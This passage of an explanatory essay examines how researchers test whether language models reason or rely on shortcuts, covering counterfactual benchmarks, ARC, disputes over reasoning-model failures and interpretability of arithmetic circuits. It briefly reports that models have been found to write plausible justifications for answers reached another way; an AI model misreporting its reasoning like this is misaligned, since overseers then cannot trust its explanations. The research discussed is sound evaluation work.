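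Some of Fodor's examples support a weaker conclusion than he draws. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts do twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest ones. Language models scored about the same on both. Fodor infers that the models were working differently from people and might be relying on superficial rules. The first inference is plausible, but a different process need not be superficial. A system with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence would also differ from people in which questions it found hard.

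In February 2025, Fodor expected reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, to have the same weaknesses. OpenAI had only recently announced o3, and he acknowledged that hardly anyone had yet evaluated such models independently. He said nobody should assume the improvements held generally until someone had checked them on novel problems.

### What new problems rule out

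The obvious reply to Fodor is that a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem first published after its training ended. If it does as well on these problems as on older ones, memorised answers explain very little of its score.

This reply works against contamination but not against every kind of shortcut. BERT scored 84% on MNLI questions it hadn't seen in training, but they came from the same source as its training examples and had the same regularities, so the shortcut kept working. New problems are more convincing if they also differ in form from earlier ones and if a crude rule is unlikely to produce the answer. A solver needs only a slight hint to beat chance on a two-choice test, but a rule of thumb is much less likely to produce a particular large number that depends on a long calculation.

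FrontierMath comes close to meeting these conditions. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark and did not publish them. Fodor considers this an improvement but objects that the examiners mark only the final answer, so a model might reach it by complex but superficial rules. This objection was more plausible when models solved few of the problems. When the hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. If superficial rules can solve nearly all of these, it is harder to say why using them isn't mathematical ability.

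Part of the rise from 5% may also be due to corrected problems. Epoch AI (2026) says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that its update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

There is also some doubt about how secret the problems were. Fodor notes that OpenAI was a major funder of FrontierMath and had at least some of the solutions by early 2025. He says it's unclear how the company used them, and nothing he cites shows that it trained its models on them. But keeping problems unpublished is supposed to assure outsiders that models haven't memorised the answers, and it can't do that when the developer holds some of the solutions. A high score from a company that had never had access to FrontierMath would be better evidence against memorisation than the same score from OpenAI.

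## What changing the questions reveals

Several mechanisms may explain why a model correctly answers a problem it has never seen. Researchers can rule out some of them by controlled variation, changing one feature of a question while holding the rest fixed to see what the answer depends on. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant very accurately. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones. Researchers could test for this by adding a ruler to a photograph of a benign lesion. If the classification changed, the ruler must be responsible, because nothing else in the picture was different.

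Mitchell notes that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments, and that most AI researchers have not adopted their methods.

### One sum in two number systems

Suppose a language model answers 81 when asked for 45 + 36. It may be using a general procedure for adding in columns, or it may be repeating a result memorized from its training data. To find out which, a researcher needs a question for which the two mechanisms would produce different answers.

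The same sum in base 9 is such a question. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and the second column from the right counts nines instead of tens. Column addition works as usual, except that the carry happens at nine. In the right-hand column, 5 + 6 is eleven, or one nine and two units, which gives 2 and a carry of 1. In the next column, 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. The answer is 82, but a model that repeats the familiar base-10 answer will give 81.

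Many other sums would not distinguish the two mechanisms. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both bases because neither column adds up to nine or more.

A third possibility is that the model can add but has misunderstood base 9. The researcher can check this by asking which number follows 48 in base 9. The answer is 50. If the model gets this right and still answers 81 to the sum, it can use base 9 for counting but isn't using it for addition.

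*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this design for eleven tasks, changing a convention in each while keeping the reasoning as similar as possible. The table shows some of GPT-4's results with instructions to think step by step. The last column shows how often the model passed a simple check that it had understood the new convention.

| Task | Changed convention | Accuracy, usual convention | Accuracy, changed convention | Passed the check |
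|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program does | counting positions in a list from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap starting places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 could always say where the knights and bishops now stood, but its verdicts were only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of an early version of Anthropic's Claude at addition fell even further, from 99% in base 10 to 1% in base 9. But it passed the comprehension check less than half of the time, so it may not have understood the instruction.

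Familiarity seems to partly explain GPT-4's results. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but much rarer. On most tasks, though, its accuracy under the new convention was still above chance, so Wu and colleagues don't conclude that it was only reciting. They think a model can have both general skills and narrow, memorised procedures.

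Wu and colleagues also showed GPT-4 sixteen worked examples before each sum. Its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88%, which reduced the gap with base 10 from about 60 percentage points to under 12. They emphasise the gap that remained, but the examples removed about four fifths of the shortfall, so most of it can't have been due to an inability to add in base 9. This version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so the figures are of little use for judging current models.

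### Old problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, made a smaller change in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The resulting 5,000 questions need the same steps as the originals. The team reasoned that these changes should not affect a model that solves the problems by logic, but would lower the score of one that imitates solutions from its training data. In a separate set, they also added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

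| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85% | 81% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned (Google) | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned (Meta) | 74% | 75% | 19% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models of the time could not reason logically. They write that all models did worse with new numbers, though in their own figures GPT-4o hardly changed and Llama 3 did slightly better.

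In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models. Their analysis accounted for the 50 versions of each question being closely related, not independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, so Mirzadeh and colleagues had changed two things at once. A model that reasons perfectly but makes mistakes in long multiplication would also do worse. When they corrected for the size of the numbers, the drop in scores was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Another test let the models write a short program to do the arithmetic, and one of the eight, phi-2, then showed no significant drop. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than that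 the models were repeating patterns from their training.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect. An accuracy of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so researchers could easily miss a real drop of a few points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions their critics prefer, though they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much. New numbers seem to hurt some small models, for different reasons, and the experiment seems to be weak evidence about language models in general.

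The drops in the last column are too large to raise this kind of doubt, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

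This looks like a clear mistake, because small kiwis still count as kiwis, but it's less clear that some of the other added clauses are irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Someone used to school problems, in which every number usually matters, might well leave out the donated items, as o1-preview did. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect such fragile performance from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they don't report testing any pupils.

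Neither study shows much about current models, because Długosz and colleagues retested only older models with fewer than 30 billion weights. A somewhat later result comes from *Semantic Deception* (2025), a study of how misleading wording affects arithmetic. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly worked out that it had to add 34,825 and 6,071, but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. *Semantic Deception* describes this as a single data point.

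### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers can also keep the subject of a question and change the task. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" begins with why exams work for people, who misunderstand concepts in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven, for example, will define haikus wrongly and also write faulty ones, so one good question can expose the error. Let F be the set of all the ways people interpret a concept, including the correct one. The paper defines a keystone as a smallest set of questions that someone whose interpretation is in F can answer without a mistake only if that interpretation is correct. Passing the keystone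 therefore shows that such a person understands the concept.

This guarantee doesn't extend to a system whose interpretation lies outside F. A language model could answer every keystone question correctly and still answer other questions wrongly in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't.

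Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time to edit an example as instructed. For deciding whether something was an example, the paper reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. This is double the error rate, scaled so that 1 corresponds to guessing, so the models were wrong in about 27.5% of these cases.

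The weak point is the assumption that a definition is a keystone for people. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and then fail to find one in an exam. Researchers would need to measure the gap between defining and using a concept in people too before they could show that it is peculiar to models. Some of the labels also depended on judgement, such as whether a Reddit post displayed a certain psychological bias, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The reasoning about F doesn't depend on any of these results, though.

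### Chollet's definition of intelligence

If rewording a familiar question can upset a model, one might prefer to test it only on unfamiliar ones. François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, gave a theoretical reason for doing so in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He observed that skill at any particular task can be bought. With enough training data, or enough knowledge supplied by programmers, a machine can become excellent at chess without being able to do anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Much simplified, what a system shows by mastering a task is

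difficulty of generalising to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. Their scores would not show this difference, because a score records only the standard they reached.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to apply this idea. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the left grid into the right one in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering earlier answers shouldn't help. The rules require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. However, Chollet could not limit how much practice a developer gives a model on similar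 puzzles.

Language models did very poorly on ARC until OpenAI's o3-preview reached human-level scores in December 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on this first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models solve the tasks by the rules the designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-type tasks that each concern a basic concept, such as "top and bottom". They asked the models for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged whether the rule was the intended one.

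Suppose the intended rule is to delete the topmost shape. When a model receives the grid as text, the colours appear as digits. If the topmost shape in every example also has the lowest digit, "delete the shape with the lowest digit" gives the right grids too, but it doesn't use the concept of top and bottom.

When Beger and colleagues presented the grids as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but the rules they stated relied on surface features more often than people's did and captured the intended idea less often. When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy fell sharply, yet they often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overrate their grasp of the concepts with text and underrate it with pictures. This conclusion depends on the models' explanations being accurate, and a model may state a rule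 that it did not use.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to discover the goal and how to reach it by trying things out. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which brings the score closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

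The best score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

A harness is the software around a model in a test. It writes the prompts, processes the answers, runs the tools, keeps track of what has happened so far and sets the number of attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model that acts in the world as the combination of a model and its harness. In a long game, keeping track of earlier events can make a great difference, because a model that no longer has access to its earlier discoveries has to make them again.

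The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't depend on who made the model. The 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model has in view. Each score therefore measures Astra combined with other software, and there is no score for Astra alone.

Which score to use depends on the question. A company that wants to buy a system will get the model together with OpenAI's software, so the higher figure may be the relevant one. To compare models from different developers, one needs the same harness for all of them, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. (Even a common harness may suit some models better than others.)

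The difference between the two scores is more informative about Astra's ability than either score alone. The weights presumably didn't change, so Astra's failures in the Standard harness can't all have been due to an inability to work out the games. The other harness may also have contributed to the solutions. By Chollet's definition, whatever the developers put into the harness is part of the system's built-in knowledge. A general method for keeping notes would add little to that knowledge, while hints about this type of game would add a lot. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence.

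### Predicting people's choices

The tests described so far compare a model's answers with the right answers. Researchers can instead compare them with people's answers, including the mistakes, in the hope that a model that chooses like people also thinks like them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on 160 psychological experiments rewritten as text, with more than ten million choices by the participants. Centaur predicts what people will choose in a wide range of experiments. Binz and his colleagues see it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

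Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that Centaur's training rewarded it for agreeing with people's choices. High agreement is therefore expected whether or not Centaur reaches those choices the way people do. They call inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour the ascription fallacy.

The main test uses the two-step task, which psychologists designed to separate two ways of learning. A player chooses between two doors. The left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue room, but sometimes each leads to the other room. Either room may contain a reward. Suppose the player takes the left door, ends up in the blue room, and finds a reward. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose the left door again, while one who plans will choose the right door, because it usually leads to the blue room.

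Da Pelo and colleagues gave this task to other language models, which had no special training on it but could look up information about its structure. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur does, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also found that models without Centaur's training could match human brain scans about as closely as Centaur does, which weakens another argument for Centaur.

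This shows that a good fit does not require anything specific to Centaur. It doesn't show that Centaur processes the task differently from people, since all of these models might process it in a human-like way. Better evidence comes from changing Centaur's instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the description of some experiments with a command to always answer with the same letter. A person who understood this command would follow it instead of playing the game. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, although less well than before. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices that it could use without the instructions.

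Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, take a more favourable view of such models, but they agree that fit alone is not enough. A model can match people very well on average and still fail in the conditions an experiment was designed around, such as the rare accidents in the two-step task. They count Centaur's breadth in its favour, because a fit across many experiments is less likely to be a coincidence. To support a claim about mechanism, they would also compare several models that differ in known ways, to find which features a model needs to behave as people do.

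### Ability that a test fails to bring out

Researchers can make the opposite mistake of concluding from a failure that a model lacks an ability. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, warns of this in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He applies the distinction between competence and performance to machines as well as people, and argues that a fair comparison must put both under the same constraints.

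One of Firestone's examples concerns images that look like coloured noise to people but that an image-labelling program confidently identifies as objects, such as an armadillo. Part of this apparent difference in perception comes from the permitted answers, because the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say "noise". When Firestone and a colleague gave participants some of the program's labels and asked which one it had chosen, the participants did much better than chance.

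Andrew Lampinen found another unequal comparison in research on grammar. In "The pupils that the teacher near the windows praises are happy", "praises" has to agree with "teacher" and "are" with "pupils", although other nouns come between them. Earlier researchers had reported that language models handled such nested sentences less reliably than people, but the people had received instructions and a lot of practice, and the models had received neither. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, still much less help than the people had received. The model then did better than the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

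Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), identify two ways people underrate machines. One is to overlook conditions that stop a model from using an ability it has. For example, a model may answer badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, but consistently give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Answering the question requires talking about grammar as well as knowing it. The other way is to dismiss a successful procedure because it isn't the one people use, a prejudice similar to the one Block rejected with his example of the Martians. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to study which procedures a model uses and how well they work, without assuming that only the human procedure counts. They don't claim that models have every ability they appear to lack.

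Changing the questions can also test explanations for why models fail. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports recent models' results on picture-based questions about space and physics. Several scored not much better than a program that always gives the same answer. Perhaps they could reason about the scenes but couldn't see them clearly. To test part of this explanation, the researchers added visual grain to the pictures and asked the same questions again. At the highest level of grain, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell by only 0.1 percentage points and Claude Opus 5's fell by 6.1, the largest drop of any model. Grain therefore doesn't seem to be a major cause of failure. But the models may still have misread the clean pictures, since adding grain would barely lower the score of a model that already couldn't make them out.

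### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Both kinds of mistake are at issue in an exchange that began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step while the rules stayed the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least

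2^n − 1 moves

so three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even when Shojaee and her colleagues included a correct procedure in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit in how the models reason, because a system that can follow a general procedure should not need to rediscover it for each size.

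Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move within a limited number of tokens. When asked instead for a short program that would produce the moves, they succeeded with stacks they had failed to solve move by move. He also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, yet the models received zero for not solving them. Lawsen later said he had written the piece partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

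The objection about impossible puzzles is correct and serious. The objection about length explains less, because models were already doing badly at around ten discs, where a solution at ten tokens a move takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. The programs are weak evidence of reasoning, because many programming textbooks include solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and a model could have memorised one.

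In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the original paper's tests. When they left out the impossible river crossings, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. When they let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes most of the problem of length, the models still had difficulty at about eight discs. For the models of that year, the original paper was therefore wrong about the river crossings and at least partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

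It remains unclear whether the Hanoi failures show that models lack the procedure or that they know it but execute it slightly unreliably. Most people who understand the procedure would also make a mistake somewhere if they had to write down a thousand moves. A solver that knows the procedure and gets each move right with a probability of 0.999 would, if slips are independent, complete ten discs without error only 36% of the time and fifteen discs practically never. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking where the errors fall and whether they look like random slips, which a score for complete solutions doesn't record.

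### Methods that agree on every question

Suppose that a newer model gets every base-9 sum right, including 45 + 36 = 82. This rules out reciting sums from base 10. But the model might still be using either of two methods. It might carry at nine, as described earlier, or it might convert the numbers to base 10, where they are 41 and 33, add them to get 74, and convert the result back to 82. Both methods give the right answer to every base-9 sum, so correct answers can't distinguish them, just as they couldn't distinguish Anna's method from Ben's.

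An answer of 74 would suggest that the model had forgotten to convert back, but better models make fewer such mistakes. One could also ask the model to show its working, but Shah and colleagues warn that this is unreliable, because researchers have found models that write plausible justifications for answers they reached some other way.

Changing the questions can also rule out only the mechanisms that someone has thought to test, so Długosz and colleagues are cautious about their explanations. For example, one small model's drop in accuracy disappeared when the prompt made it list the quantities first, which leads them to suggest that the model loses track of which number belongs to which object. They call this a hypothesis, and say that confirming it would require altering the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answers.

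## What measurements inside a model reveal

A language model is a program, so researchers can record every number it calculates while it answers a question, change some of these numbers, and run the same question again. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses these methods to work out a model's procedure. Its researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of connected parts inside the network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

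### Probing, ablation and activation patching

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues used the field's three main tools to study how language models solve short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mostly with a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Like most language models, it is a transformer. In each layer, attention copies information from one position in the text to another, and then a block of units called neurons processes the information at each position.

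Probing is the weakest tool. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from the activity at one place in the model. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and position to predict the answer to the sum. The probes predicted it accurately only at the final position (the equals sign), and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards.

A probe can show where in the model the answer becomes easy to read, but not whether the model uses it. The probe would succeed equally well if the later layers ignored the information. A probe may also calculate the answer itself. The text "226 − 68 =" contains everything needed to find 158, so a probe that could subtract would get the answer from the input before the model had calculated anything. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes.

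Ablation means removing a part of the model and checking whether its answers change. Researchers may set the part's activity to zero, or to its average over many sums, which removes whatever information it carried about this particular sum. A changed answer suggests that the model depended on the part, but removing too much can damage a model so badly that it fails at everything. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of removing other parts of the same size. Removing a part that the model normally uses may also change nothing, if another part can do the same job.

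In activation patching, researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another. Nikankin and colleagues might run "21 + 17 =", save the activity, and then run "226 − 68 =" with the saved activity of a single part in place of its own. If that part carries information about the answer, 158 should become less probable and 38 more probable. They measured the effect as

effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

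where P is a probability before patching and P\* the probability afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.004. The effect is then ½ × (3 + 2) = 2.5. If patching changes nothing, it is 0.

Ablation and patching are causal interventions, in which the researcher changes the model's internal activity and measures the effect on its answers. They can show that the model uses a part, which a probe can't do because it leaves the calculation unchanged. Patching usually reveals more than ablation about what the part does, because general damage could stop the model from answering 158 but would be unlikely to make it start answering 38.

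### Two ways to add on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Adding modulo another number p means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and then worked out the method from the weights. Millière and Buckner describe the idea as representing numbers by rotations and combining the rotations. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle w × a, where w is a fixed step. (On a clock face, w is 30 degrees.) The number's coordinates are then cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network combines two such points with identities from school trigonometry:

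cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the point for a + b. For every candidate answer c, the network then computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

and picks the c for which this is largest. In the case of 7 + 8, the candidate 3 gives cos(360°) = 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The candidate 4 gives cos(330°) = 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the dial, gives cos(180°) = −1.

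With 113 numbers around one circle, the wrong answers next to the right one would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses several circles with different steps and adds up the scores. The right answer scores highest on every circle, while the wrong answers that come close mostly differ from one circle to another.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles to add numbers. When they removed these five from the calculation, the network did no better than chance, and removing everything else slightly improved its performance. The network's initial representation of the numbers also contained a sixth circle, which the later parts hardly used. A probe could presumably have read a number's position on this circle, so a researcher who relied on probes alone might have concluded that the network used it to add.

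Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on new questions rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The network's circuit for addition had been growing steadily before the jump, while the test score was still low. Nanda and colleagues found this by repeatedly removing either the five circles or everything else during training. The score rose only when the network lost its memorised answers. For a while before that, the network had both the memorised answers and the addition circuit, but the test score showed only that it was failing.

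### The pizza method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the clock and describe another, the pizza, which they found in very similar networks. The pizza method also starts with two points on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. By another trigonometric identity, the coordinates of this midpoint are

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

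The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. For pairs that add up to 3 on a 12-hour dial, that line runs from halfway between 1 and 2 to halfway between 7 and 8. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network finds the answer by determining which slice contains the midpoint.

The factor in front depends on the difference between the numbers. It determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and so how strong the network's signal is. The final signal for a candidate c is approximately

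|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

so it is the clock's signal multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The table shows the signal for the right answer with a single circle.

| Numbers | Answer on a 12-hour dial | Clock signal | Pizza signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 12 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the sum. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. Zhong and colleagues trained one network of each type to add modulo 59, and both got every answer right.

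An examiner who sees only the answers can't tell the two networks apart. But a network produces a number for every candidate before it picks one, and Zhong and colleagues used these numbers to define what they call distance irrelevance. They took the number for the right answer to each question and calculated

average spread among questions with the same a − b / spread among all questions

In a pure pizza network, questions with the same difference between the two numbers get the same signal, so the ratio is close to 0. It is higher in a clock network, where the difference shouldn't matter. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. A second measurement compares how the output responds to small changes in the representations of the first and second number. As the two formulas predict, the responses were almost identical in the pizza network (99%) and quite different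 in the clock network (33%).

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from the pizza network. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the pizza network's outputs, but the clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still accounted for 75%. If nobody had thought of the pizza method, 75% might have looked like decent support for the clock.

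### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which would make them a weaker example of equal scores from different procedures. The paper compares this algorithm with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would leave several possibilities. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the network outputs the one that best fits all the circles.

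In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of trained networks, as well as the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the first layer of neurons received the number pairs in nearly the same arrangement, the disc of midpoints that was thought to be unique to the pizza network. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

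Part of this disagreement is about how much detail to include when describing a procedure (Marr's middle level). McCracken and colleagues point out that programmers consider a search algorithm the same whichever data structure holds its list of places to visit. By that standard, the clock and the pizza could be one algorithm even if Zhong and colleagues were right about every detail. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make a factual claim about what the two networks compute, and it conflicts with the earlier claim. If they are right, the difference between 0.17 and 0.85 presumably comes from how later parts of the networks complete the computation.

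The formulas still show that two procedures can agree on every answer and differ in the strength of their signals, but it is less certain that these networks are an example. The two sides disagree even though both had access to every weight in a tiny network that does one kind of sum, which suggests the question would be harder to settle for a large language model.

The choice of measurement can also make a network look more complicated than it is. Networks trained to multiply modulo p seemed to use nearly all the available frequencies, so researchers concluded that their method was unlike addition and much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. When the networks are analysed with the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the method is a form of addition.

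The trick resembles using logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 5 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves 5 when divided by 7. A network that multiplies this way can use the same circles as for addition. So when researchers fail to find a simple mechanism, the network may not have one, or they may have looked for it in the wrong terms.

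### Addition by many partial rules

A language model learns ordinary arithmetic along with everything else in its training data, unlike toy networks, which learn only modular arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether such a model follows a general procedure, as a child does when adding in columns, or has memorised the answers.

Researchers used patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. A few attention components copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later layers build up the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance by their measure. It needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of these layers.

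Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One of them responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, for example, or falls within a certain range. No one rule determines the answer, but several together can. As a simplified example, suppose one rule raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another raises it for results from 140 to 165, and a third raises it for results that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three rules.

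Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they removed all the neurons that followed a given type of rule. On sums to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, generally more than on other sums. Accuracy did not fall further partly because the remaining rules still made the right answer more likely. Removing neurons from several of the relevant rules at once reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant ones.

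So the model neither added in columns nor looked up stored answers, and anyone choosing between only those two hypotheses would have been wrong. The bag of heuristics may still count as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues think that networks doing modular addition also combine partial clues until only one number fits, and they call this an algorithm. The more important difference may be how many sums the rules cover. The toy networks get every sum right because their rules fit together for all pairs of numbers, while Llama's rules have gaps, and some respond to most but not all of the sums they should. When Llama got a sum wrong, it still had plenty of relevant rules, but they gave the right answer slightly less support.

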